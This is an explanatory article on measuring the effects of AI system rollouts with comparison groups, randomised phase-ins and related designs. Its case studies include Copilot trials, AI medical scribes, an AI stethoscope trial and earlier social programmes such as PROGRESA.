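# Measuring the effects of AI systems while they are rolled out to whole populations

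## Why a rollout needs a comparison group

A rollout is the period in which a government, company or health service extends an AI system from a few trial users to everyone it employs or cares for. Evaluating a rollout means estimating what the system changed, such as how many more cases an office closed or how many more illnesses doctors detected. Researchers in medicine and public policy have worked on this kind of problem for more than half a century, with vaccines, welfare programmes and traffic laws, and most of their methods also apply to AI. All of these methods require comparing the people or places that have the system with similar ones that do not have it yet.

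AI rollouts often leave nobody without the system to serve as a comparison group. Brodie (2026) reported in *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027* that public employees in Monaco should get a dedicated assistant from 2027. If they all get it in the same week, the government will later know how many people logged in and how much work its staff did in 2028, but not how much work the same staff would have done that year without the assistant.

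### One outcome out of two

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the definition that most evaluators now use, building on Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Take one unit, which may be a person, an office or a hospital. Write $Y(1)$ for its outcome over some period with the AI system, and $Y(0)$ for its outcome over the same period without it. The effect of the system on that unit is

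$$Y(1) - Y(0)$$

Statisticians call a unit's results with and without the AI system its potential outcomes. Only one of them can be observed, since an office that had the system in March has no results for March without it. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For a unit that has the system, the missing outcome is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people or places over the same period without the system. People often use last year's figure as a stand-in, but it comes from a different period.

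Suppose an office closes 100 cases a week before it gets an AI tool and 112 afterwards. Over the same months, similar offices without the tool also change.

| | Cases a week before | Cases a week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the AI tool | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Offices without it | 100 | 108 | +8 |

The before-and-after gain is 12. But the offices without the tool improved by 8, perhaps because someone simplified a form. The best guess is therefore that $Y(0)$ is 108 and the tool's effect is 4, a third of the apparent gain.

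That answer assumes that both groups would have changed alike if nobody had bought the tool. If the office with the tool had just hired two people and would have reached 111 anyway, the effect is 1. If it would have reached 104, the effect is 8. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because we can't observe how the office would have done without the tool. Evaluation designs differ mainly in how well they justify the assumption.

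In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. The American psychologist Donald Campbell challenged this claim in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). Deaths had changed by similar amounts in earlier years without a crackdown. Ribicoff had also acted because 1955 was so bad, and deaths tend to fall back towards the trend after an extreme year, with or without a crackdown. Deaths also fell in four comparable states in 1956. Connecticut's rate then kept dropping faster than theirs for several years, which persuaded Campbell that the crackdown had some effect, though a smaller and less certain one than 40 lives saved. Similarly, an office that buys an AI tool when its backlog peaks can expect the backlog to shrink even if the tool has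 no effect.

### What chance does for a comparison

Finding people without the system is usually easy in the early months. Finding people without it who are otherwise the same is harder, because the ones who get a new tool first tend to be unusual. Imagine a tool that adds 4 cases a week wherever it goes, and imagine that the keenest offices sign up for it. Those offices would have closed 110 cases without it, while the rest close 104. An analyst who compares the two groups sees 114 against 104, a gap of 10, of which the tool contributed 4 and keenness 6. Writing $E$ for an average over a group, the general form is

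$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{has it}]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{has it}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{lacks it}]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Selection bias is the difference that would have existed between the groups even without the system. An analyst can adjust for an office's size or past performance, but not for its staff's keenness to adopt the system, because the database doesn't record it.

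A lottery removes that bias on average. If a coin flip decides which offices get the tool, keen offices end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do offices with bad managers, old computers or some trait that nobody has thought of. With only a few offices, the groups can still differ by chance. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this difference, which shrinks as the number of offices grows, and express it as the margin of error around a trial's result. A lottery reveals only the average effect over the group, not the effect on any one office.

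*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout with a randomly chosen comparison group. When Microsoft first sold Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worked with 66 firms that agreed to assign some of those licences at random, in a trial with 7,137 workers. Before anyone had a licence, the workers who would get one spent 11.58 hours a week on email and the others spent 11.73. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of 25 such measures. Two differences were borderline, about as many as chance alone would produce.

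Randomly assigning individuals does not always make sense, because a tool may change how a whole office passes work around, or one colleague may show another how to use it. Researchers then randomly assign clusters, meaning groups such as clinics, schools or offices that receive the system as a unit. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) did this with 205 British general practices in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. Ninety-six practices got an AI stethoscope, which records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals and flags signs of three heart conditions, and 109 carried on as before. The practices had about 1.55 million registered patients, but the trial gives less information than one that assigned each patient separately, because patients of the same practice share doctors and a neighbourhood.

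### Offering a tool and using it

Doctors hardly used the stethoscope, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per hundred patients. Use fell in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and fitted badly with the electronic records, one of the trial's leaders explains in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a news item from Imperial College London (Medcalf).

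Kelshiker and colleagues compared all the patients of the 96 practices that had the stethoscope, including those never examined with it, with all the patients of the 109 practices that did not. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering access, whether or not anyone takes it up. The practices with the stethoscope detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial therefore gave no sign of a benefit, and an increase in detection of more than about 2% is unlikely.

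After a conference talk in August 2025, the *Guardian* had reported a quite different result, that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The statistician Thomas Lumley explained the discrepancy in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The talk had used the same trial but compared patients whom a doctor had examined with the stethoscope to similar-looking patients in the other practices. In the published paper, that comparison gives a ratio of 2.33 for heart failure. But doctors choose whom to examine. A reader, Florian Klinglmueller, commented on the post that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, so more of them probably had undiagnosed heart failure. The researchers adjusted for such differences as well as they could. The ratio may still partly reflect a real benefit,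 but, as Lumley put it, "we no longer really have randomised evidence on that question".

Researchers can still use the lottery to estimate the effect of use. In the Copilot trial, the offer of a licence cut email time by an average of 1.3 hours a week across a group in which many people rarely opened the tool. Dillon and colleagues then estimated the saving for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Their figures imply that winning the lottery raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. If the whole saving came from those extra users, each of them saved 1.29 / 0.36, or about 3.6 hours a week. But this calculation treats someone who used Copilot one week in three as a non-user, and if such people saved time too, 3.6 is too high.

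A ministry deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should look first at the intention-to-treat effect, because many of its staff won't use the tool either. The effect of use matters more when the ministry next decides whether to spend money on training or on making the tool fit better with existing software.

### How a rollout loses its comparison

Officially releasing a system to everyone at once is the most obvious way to lose a comparison group. Campbell observed that governments usually put a reform into effect "across the board", which leaves only the record of previous years to compare with. This is also the loss an administrator can most easily avoid or reverse. Before the launch, the administrator only has to change the schedule so that some people get access later. After the launch, a provider can still withdraw access from a small random group, though people who have grown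 used to a tool will object more than people who never had it.

Private use is harder to see. The British think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025, and 30% said they used AI at work (Hill 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*). Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department had not given them, or about 18% of everyone surveyed. If a ministry makes half its staff wait for the official assistant, some of those waiting will therefore already be using AI. The Copilot trial had the same problem, because some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway and both groups could use ChatGPT.

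The comparison is still valid when people use AI tools privately, but it measures something different. Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Here the alternative to the official assistant is whatever people have found for themselves, so the measured effect will usually be smaller than the effect of AI compared with no AI. For a purchasing decision, that may even be the right effect to measure. An employer can prevent only some private use, because it can block sites on work computers but not on people's phones. Asking both groups what they use is easier and probably more informative.

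Once an AI system has caused lasting changes in habits, skills and institutions, removing it does not restore the earlier state. Holland gives the contrasting example of a light switch, which lets you see a room both lit and dark because the first state has no effect on the second. This condition is called causal transience. A child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend the same year on the old one. AI tools at work are probably more like the arithmetic course than the switch. After two years with a drafting assistant, some recruits may never have learned to write a difficult letter unaided, and the ministry may have cut posts or reorganised its teams. Taking the assistant away would then show how an office copes with losing it, not $Y(0)$, the outcome if the office had never had it.

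That is a reason to measure early, but some effects may take longer to appear. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot changed how people handled email, which they could do alone, but left time in meetings about the same. They suspect larger changes need whole teams to adjust. A comparison that ends after six months would miss those changes, and one that runs for years may not stay valid.

### Reforms as experiments

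Campbell proposed an administrative remedy for most of this in 1969. He wanted governments to introduce reforms in ways that would show whether they worked, and then keep, change or drop them accordingly. When a good is scarce, he argued, a lottery is a fair way to share it out and also yields a comparison group, as in the trials of the Salk polio vaccine. When a reform will eventually reach everyone, logistics usually force a staggered start, so officials can draw lots to decide who starts first and who starts last. He called this "staged innovation". He also warned that a before-and-after record can reveal only abrupt changes, because the effects of a gradual reform can't be distinguished from everything else that is changing. This warning applies to AI systems because they often spread a few licences at a time and change with every update.

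Governments took up part of the idea. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, from the American research organisation MDRC, describes a revolution in support for randomised trials of social programmes between 1970 and the early 2000s. Welfare studies in those years disproved an early belief that such trials had to be small and tightly controlled. HM Treasury's guide to evaluation, the *Magenta Book*, now advises British government departments that they may need to find a comparison group and collect baseline data before a programme starts, and that the order of a rollout can determine whether they learn anything from an evaluation.

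Four designs can provide a comparison group during a rollout. In a randomised phase-in, chance decides who gets the system first and who waits. A stepped-wedge trial spreads a randomised phase-in over several planned steps, and researchers measure every unit in every period until all of them have the system. Regression discontinuity suits a system that goes only to cases on one side of a cut-off, such as a threshold on a risk score, and compares cases just above and just below it. Synthetic control suits a system adopted by a single city or country. Researchers compare the adopter with a weighted average of places without the system, weighted to match the adopter's record before the change.

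## What usage figures, self-reports and volunteer pilots show

Many organisations evaluate an AI rollout without any of these designs. They count users, ask them how much time they save, or compare volunteers who got the system with colleagues who did not. For two products, an office assistant and software that drafts medical notes, researchers have also run randomised trials, which give some idea of how much to trust the weaker methods.

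### Copilot in the British government

From October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in twelve British public bodies had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Dillon and colleagues had tested in 66 firms. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average time saved at 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

That figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Service averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each band and 60 minutes for the top one. It did not survey anyone without a licence or measure anything before the trial began, so users had to guess how long the day's work would have taken without Copilot.

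The people who answered were probably also keener on Copilot than the rest. In a typical month about 20% of licence holders did not open Copilot at all, yet only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. If the 13,000 or so who did not answer had saved no time, the average for everyone with a licence would be 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the survey does not rule it out. The Service also could not tell what people did with the time they saved.

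One of the twelve bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at the use of its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department got 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

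The department then corrected its figures, which the cross-government survey had not done, by counting time as a loss if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours a task to 0.5, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Multiplying the department's averages by the number of tasks gives a total saving of roughly 55 minutes per diarist per working day before the correction and roughly 25 after it. The correction may go too far, since a task that people do only because they have Copilot can still be worth doing. But asking users only how much time they saved leaves each of them to decide whether to count such tasks.

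Researchers checked the diaries by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others. They took longer on a spreadsheet analysis, 25 minutes compared with about 21, and did it less accurately, although the diarists had reported saving time on data analysis. Each comparison had only two or three people per group, so one slow worker could change any of these results.

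The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it, so the finding does not show that productivity stayed the same. Volunteers received about 70% of the licences, and the department allocated the other 30% or so at random to make the users more representative. The staff who missed out in that draw formed a randomised comparison group, and the department could have learned more with little extra effort by surveying them, but it did not. It spoke to six non-users and watched five at work, all chosen from colleagues whom the diarists had named.

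Of the three evaluations, only the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a large comparison group. The department gave licences, first come, first served, to 3,549 head-office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. It later surveyed them and a sample of staff without licences in similar grades and business areas, and received replies from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This is better than asking how much time Copilot saved, because nobody has to imagine a day without it. The answers are still self-reports, and the department had no figures from before the trial.

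Users reported spending about 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar traits put the gap at 11 or 12 minutes, and also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19, the figure the department published. The department explains this increase by saying that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That is possible, but the department measured interest near the end of the trial, by asking people how interested they had been when they first heard of Copilot, and months of using it may have affected their memories. Users and non-users also differed far more in interest than in age or grade, so the adjustment depends on a fairly small number of keen people without a licence. Adjusting for this one attitude changed the result by 7 or 8 minutes, and adjusting for another that nobody measured might change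 it as much.

The 19 minutes also seems to be a saving per task, not a total. The department's outcome was an average over the eight tasks, and its separate estimates for them, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, average 19.4. The total would then be 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe, since only 30% of users claimed to save more than an hour. The estimates include 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, which took longer with Copilot according to the diaries at Business and Trade.

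Copilot may well save civil servants time. In the randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers offered a licence spent about 16 fewer minutes on email each working day, so a total saving of 26 minutes could be right. But nobody knows what the government surveys would have shown for a tool that saved no time.

### AI scribes in American clinics

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then edits. Hospitals hope it will reduce paperwork and therefore burnout. AI scribes are useful for comparing methods of measurement because patient-record software also logs how long each doctor spends writing.

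*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of volunteers at six health systems, taken before they received a scribe from the company Abridge and again after 30 days. The share with symptoms of burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

That is a large change for one month, and the scribe may not have caused all of it. Of the 451 people who enrolled, 179 did not complete both surveys, and those who were disappointed with the scribe may have been more likely to drop out. Some clinicians may have volunteered when their paperwork was at its worst. They would then have felt better a month later even without the scribe, just as traffic deaths in Connecticut could be expected to fall after a record year. Abridge sent out the surveys at five of the six sites, the replies were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions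 began with "With Abridge". People who like a new tool may answer such questions generously.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' reports with software logs. Before 79 clinicians in Hawaii started using the scribe, 32% said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours. With the scribe, 8% did. Logged after-hours work fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, from 27.5 to 23.9, which could be due to chance. The logged figures cover only the 45 heaviest users, so the two groups differ, but heavy users should have saved the most time. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe made the work less tiring, which would be a benefit even though clinicians reported it as fewer hours.

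Logs avoid errors of memory, but they don't remove the differences between volunteers and everyone else. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 University of Chicago clinicians who had volunteered for an AI scribe with 478 who did not use it. Before the pilot, the volunteers were more proficient with the record system but slower to finish their records. The researchers therefore estimated each clinician's probability of being a user, $p$, from traits such as specialty and past note-writing time. They gave each user a weight of $1-p$ and each non-user a weight of $p$. A user with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of only 0.1, so the people who count most are those who resemble the other group. After weighting, the two groups matched on everything in the model, but not necessarily on enthusiasm or on how busy they expected to be.

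By this comparison, users spent 15.9% less time on notes, or 1.8 minutes less per visit. After-hours work did not differ. The median time users took to close the record of a visit fell by 7.1 hours, from 24.4 to 17.3, which would have looked like a success in a before-and-after study. But non-users had been at about 17 hours all along, and the weighted comparison showed no difference. The volunteers had probably started the pilot with an unusual backlog. Pearlman and colleagues also left out anyone who signed up and never used the scribe, so their estimates apply only to users, not to everyone who might be offered it.

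*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to a control group that carried on as before. The trial ran for two months, ahead of a system-wide rollout planned for spring 2025, according to its registration, UCLA's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. The doctors were volunteers recruited through emails and referrals from department heads, so the results may not hold for doctors who are reluctant to use a scribe.

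Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compared the products directly. Nabla came out 7.8% ahead, but the difference was barely statistically significant, so it gives hospitals only weak evidence that Nabla is better.

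The raw times in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* show why the control group mattered. Time per note fell by 41 seconds for doctors with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, but it also fell by 18 seconds for doctors without any scribe, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla, when about 23 is a better estimate. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes the same pattern in a much larger group of 3,442 doctors, where time per note fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.8 for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users.

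| Study | Who was compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 186 volunteers, before and after | Share with symptoms of burnout | 51.9% to 38.8% |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 125 volunteers and 478 weighted non-users | Logged time on notes | 15.9% less |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomised groups | Logged time on notes | 9.5% less |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Randomised groups | Logged time on notes | 1.7% less (not significant) |
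| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomised groups | Burnout score, 10 to 50, higher is better | 2.7 points better |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Randomised groups | Burnout score, 10 to 50, higher is better | 2.8 points better |

Some of the gap between 15.9% and 9.5% may be bias that a lottery removes, but Chicago also used a different product, and its clinicians spent about 11 minutes a visit on notes before the pilot, more than twice as long as the doctors at UCLA. The burnout results are even harder to compare, because one is the share of people above a threshold and the others are average scores. A fall of 13 percentage points in that share can't be converted into a change in an average score.

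Doctors with DAX reported as much relief from burnout as doctors with Nabla, although DAX barely changed the time they spent on notes. Perhaps a scribe makes writing notes less draining without making it faster, as Harvey and colleagues suspected, or perhaps doctors who have just received a tool they wanted answer a well-being survey more positively. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because the doctors rated their own well-being and everyone knew who had a scribe. The same doubt applies to a second randomised trial, of 66 practitioners in Wisconsin, announced in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

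### What usage figures are good for

Usage figures show whether people took up a system, but only if the reader checks how use was defined. The Government Digital Service reported an adoption rate of around 80%, counting anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. Over the same months at the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Both sets of figures come from Microsoft's dashboard, and an official could choose between them to present the trial as a success or a failure.

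Usage figures can also help show whether a claimed saving is plausible. Licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach the cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved a day. Copilot could save that much time on drafting a briefing, but hardly on tidying up an email.

Usage figures help explain why a trial found no effect. British doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope in the trial by Kelshiker and colleagues, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the device works for doctors who use it often. In the UCLA trial, doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits, against 29.5% for Nabla, so low take-up can't explain why DAX did worse, and anyone choosing between the two on usage alone would have picked DAX.

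Once a trial has measured an effect, usage figures can help predict it elsewhere. Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note, averaged over all visits. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, the saving in each was 23 / 0.295, or about 78 seconds. A hospital that expects its doctors to use the scribe in half their visits might hope to save an average of about 39 seconds a visit, or 13 minutes over a day of 20 patients.

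That forecast may be wrong to assume that the scribe would help as much in the extra visits as in those for which doctors already choose it. In Chicago, Pearlman and colleagues found that clinicians who used the scribe in more than 80% of visits cut their median note time by 3.7 minutes, while those who used it in fewer than 18% saved nothing. But the heaviest users had spent longer on notes than most to begin with, 10.5 minutes against 7.8 in the two middle groups, so they had more time to save. A hospital that ordered its light users to switch the scribe on for every patient would probably save much less than 3.7 minutes a visit.

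## Randomised phase-in: letting chance decide who goes first

The UCLA trial of AI scribes relied on volunteers. In a randomised phase-in, the whole organisation gets the system in an order decided by lottery, so reluctant staff take part along with keen ones and the result applies to the whole organisation. In the more common parallel trial, one group gets the system and the other goes without it until the trial ends, with no fixed date for getting it.

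### Setting up the lottery

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes a randomised phase-in of smartcard payments, run with the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh across districts with about 19 million rural people. The government ran a public works scheme that paid villagers for manual labour, and a pension scheme for people who could not work. Labourers had to collect their wages from post offices that were often far away, and officials could pocket money by reporting work that nobody had done. Under the new system, people received smartcards linked to their fingerprints. A local woman with a card reader checked each person's fingerprint against their card and paid them in cash in the village.

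The design begins with a list of the units that do not yet have the system. The researchers started with 405 subdistricts in eight districts. They left out 109, mainly because officials had already begun to enrol people there, and kept the other 296.

The next step is to stratify the list, which means sorting it into groups of similar units and drawing lots within each group. Otherwise, an unlucky draw could put most of the large or rich places in the early group. Muralidharan and colleagues stratified by district and by a score summarising social and economic conditions. They then compared the early and late groups on 45 measures from before the rollout. Five of the differences were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

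The draw put 112 subdistricts first, 139 in the middle and 45 last. The researchers needed the last group to stay on the old system until they had finished their final survey, but the government wanted to keep expanding. The middle group made both possible, because officials could go on enrolling people there while leaving the last 45 on the old system. This kept the comparison group in place for more than two years. The researchers did not survey the middle group, and the results cover only the other 157 subdistricts.

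Researchers have to measure outcomes before the last group joins, and preferably also before the first group starts. In Andhra Pradesh, researchers surveyed households from August to October 2010, shortly before the first smartcards arrived, and again in the same months of 2012. Both groups answered the same questions about recent work and pay.

The last step is to compare the groups as the lottery assigned them, even if some units did not keep to the assigned order. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts went to people with smartcards. The villages that switched fastest may have had better officials, and comparing only those villages with the late group would bring back selection bias. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore report intention-to-treat effects.

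Even so, the effects were large. Collecting a wage payment took 22 minutes less than the late group's average of 112, and the money arrived 6 to 10 days sooner. Households on the works scheme earned 24% more from it although the government spent no more, so the extra money had probably gone to officials before. The researchers estimate that the share of funds lost before reaching households fell from about 31% to 18%, but this estimate depends on a correction for households with several job cards and is statistically uncertain.

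Critics had feared that the machines would reject genuine claimants. A survey of smartcard users would have missed anyone the system had shut out. The lottery let the researchers compare all eligible households, and the share that had found work on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%.

A lottery measures the combined effect of everything introduced together, which here included new payment staff as well as fingerprint checks. To separate the two, the researchers had to use a non-random comparison. In villages that had switched, payments came sooner even for people without a card, but only cardholders received the extra money. An AI rollout that combines a tool with training and new procedures has the same problem, unless a second lottery decides which offices get the training.

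The timing also helped, because some banks had solved the main problems elsewhere in Andhra Pradesh by 2010, four years after the state started its smartcard project. The government then gave these banks the eight districts where other banks had made little progress. An organisation with a new AI tool could sort out logins and security in a pilot office before it draws lots. Otherwise, the trial would mostly measure the effects of those early problems.

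### Using a queue that already exists

A lottery is easiest to defend when there is not enough for everyone. Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid cash to mothers in poor rural households if their children attended school and the family went for health checks. The annual budget could not cover every village at once, and officials first had to verify that each place had the necessary schools and clinics. Skoufias (2005), in *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico*, argues that making use of such a delay is quite different from withholding benefits for the sake of research.

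The evaluation covered 24,000 households in 506 villages. 320 of the villages joined early and 186 joined late. By early 2000 the programme had reached 72,345 villages, so the late group made up about one in 390 of them. A country can therefore keep a useful comparison group while almost all of its rollout goes ahead.

Scarcity probably explains only part of the delay. PROGRESA had reached about 50,000 villages by the end of 1998, while the 186 control villages waited at least another year. Some of them might well have joined sooner without the evaluation.

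The draw also had a weakness that the Indian one avoided, because it took early and late villages from separate pools. Officials randomly picked the 320 early villages from 4,546 due to join in the second phase, and the 186 late ones from 1,850 due to join later. They had already decided which pool came first, so if they had put needier villages in that pool, the groups would have differed from the start. Skoufias's team at the International Food Policy Research Institute joined more than a year after the selection and could only check it in retrospect. The team could use surveys from before the first payments to subtract existing differences, but a single draw from a single list would have been safer.

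Among children reaching secondary-school age, enrolment rose by more than 20% for girls and about 10% for boys. The programme had little effect on younger children's enrolment because nearly all of them were already in school. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of social programmes, reports a gain of 14 percentage points for 14-year-old boys and no significant gain for 10-year-olds in its summary, *The Impact of Financial Incentives on School Participation in Mexico*. Skoufias also reports 12% less illness among children aged one to five. A different party won the presidency in 2000 and kept the programme, a decision the institute credits to the evidence.

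Scarcity is less obvious with software licences, since a provider can switch on a million accounts as easily as a thousand. But a ministry may still have a limited budget, few trainers or a security review to complete for each office. Officials must then choose an order anyway, and drawing lots adds little work. If nothing is scarce, staff will soon notice that they are waiting only for the sake of the evaluation.

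### How long the others should wait

A phase-in measures the full effect of a system only while the late group lacks it. Suppose half the offices start using an AI tool now and the rest start after six months. The tool helps an office close one extra case per week after one month of use, two after two months, and so on up to six, where the gain levels off.

| Months since the early group started | Gain in early offices | Gain in late offices | Difference |
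|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A study that stopped after a month would find a sixth of the eventual gain. One that compared the groups after a year would find no difference, although every office would be closing six more cases a week than it would have without the tool. If $g(t)$ is the gain after $t$ months of use and the late group waits $w$ months, the difference between the groups is $g(t)$ up to month $w$ and $g(t) - g(t-w)$ after that, which is only the effect of having started $w$ months earlier.

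A head start can still matter decades later. *Education, Income and Mobility* (Araujo and Macours, 2021) followed up people from the 506 PROGRESA villages after 20 years. According to *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?* (Parker and Vogl, 2023), this follow-up obtained data on 94% of those who had been of school age in 1997, partly through phone calls and relatives. People who had received 18 extra months of the programme at the end of primary school went on to get more education and earn more, especially women.

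But that result compares an early start with a later one, so it does not show what happens to a child who grows up with the programme instead of without it. Parker and Vogl could not use the lottery to estimate that, so they compared age groups across regions that had joined at different speeds. They found that women who had been young enough to benefit fully from the programme completed 1 to 1.6 more years of school. Their estimate relies on the assumption that early and late regions would otherwise have developed alike.

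Waiting can also change how people behave. Suppose offices would close 104 cases a week without a tool and 108 with it, a true effect of 4. If the waiting offices know that the tool arrives in June, they may put off the dullest cases and close only 102 a week in May, which raises the measured effect to 6. If they instead spend May tidying their files and close 105 a week, the measured effect falls to 3. In Mexico, a family that expected money for schooling the following year might have kept a child in class in the meantime, which would have made PROGRESA look less effective than it was.

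Organisers can reduce this problem by announcing each office's date only shortly before it starts. They can also look for it in the data. If the late group's output drops or jumps in the last weeks before it gets the tool, people are probably anticipating the change. This check needs regular records, such as weekly case counts, rather than a single survey at the end.

So the wait should be long enough for people to learn the system and for its effects to appear in the records. But AI products keep changing, which is a reason to keep the wait short. Over a two-year wait like the one in Andhra Pradesh, evaluators would measure a mixture of versions, most of them obsolete by the end. i.AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for public services, suggests in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) that evaluators might test a "frozen snapshot" of a tool and merge it with the live version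 later. That makes the result easier to interpret but leaves the test group with an older tool. For a purchasing decision, it may be better to let the tool change and evaluate the service that staff would receive.

### Lotteries for access to AI

Researchers have randomised access to AI in several large organisations, but mostly in parallel trials. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied three companies that gave software developers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the office assistant also called Copilot. They counted pull requests, the pieces of finished code that developers submit for review.

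One of the three, an electronics manufacturer that the researchers do not name, ran a true randomised phase-in. It invited 3,054 developers in September and October 2023, team by team in random order, and everyone had an invitation within about six weeks. The researchers estimate that adopting Copilot raised a developer's output by 54%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −30% to 138%, so despite its size the experiment can't distinguish a huge benefit from a substantial loss. The time between the first and last invitations was too short, and many developers had barely begun to use Copilot when the last teams joined.

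Microsoft ran a parallel trial with 1,746 developers, about half of whom got access to the tool in September 2022. Only 8.5% of that half signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but by then ChatGPT had been released and people in the control group were asking for the tool too. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April. The two groups therefore differed greatly in how they worked for only a month or two of the seven-month trial.

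The third company, the consultancy Accenture, gave 61% of 320 developers access, trained them, and made the others wait five months, as planned. Cui and colleagues combined the results from the three companies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. At Microsoft and Accenture, they also gave more weight to the weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups. They conclude that developers who adopted Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

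Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. That trial's result was negative but very imprecise, and including it would lower the combined figure to 21%. In 2022 and 2023, the tool mainly completed code that a developer had started to type, so neither figure is a good guide to today's coding agents.

The effect of merely offering Copilot was much smaller. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups got access, developers with an invitation completed 4.7% more pull requests than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers advise managers not to base forecasts on the low early take-up, since adoption rose quickly afterwards. That is sensible, but a manager who uses the 26% figure instead has to assume that later adopters gain as much as the first ones.

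The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot by Dillon and colleagues also began with a shortage of licences. Each of the 66 firms agreed to give out at least 50 licences by lottery, to recruit at least twice as many workers as it had licences to give out, and to keep the assignments unchanged for six months. Two more firms signed up but never held the lottery, and five left the trial early. This was a parallel trial, because the workers who lost the draw had no scheduled date for getting a licence.

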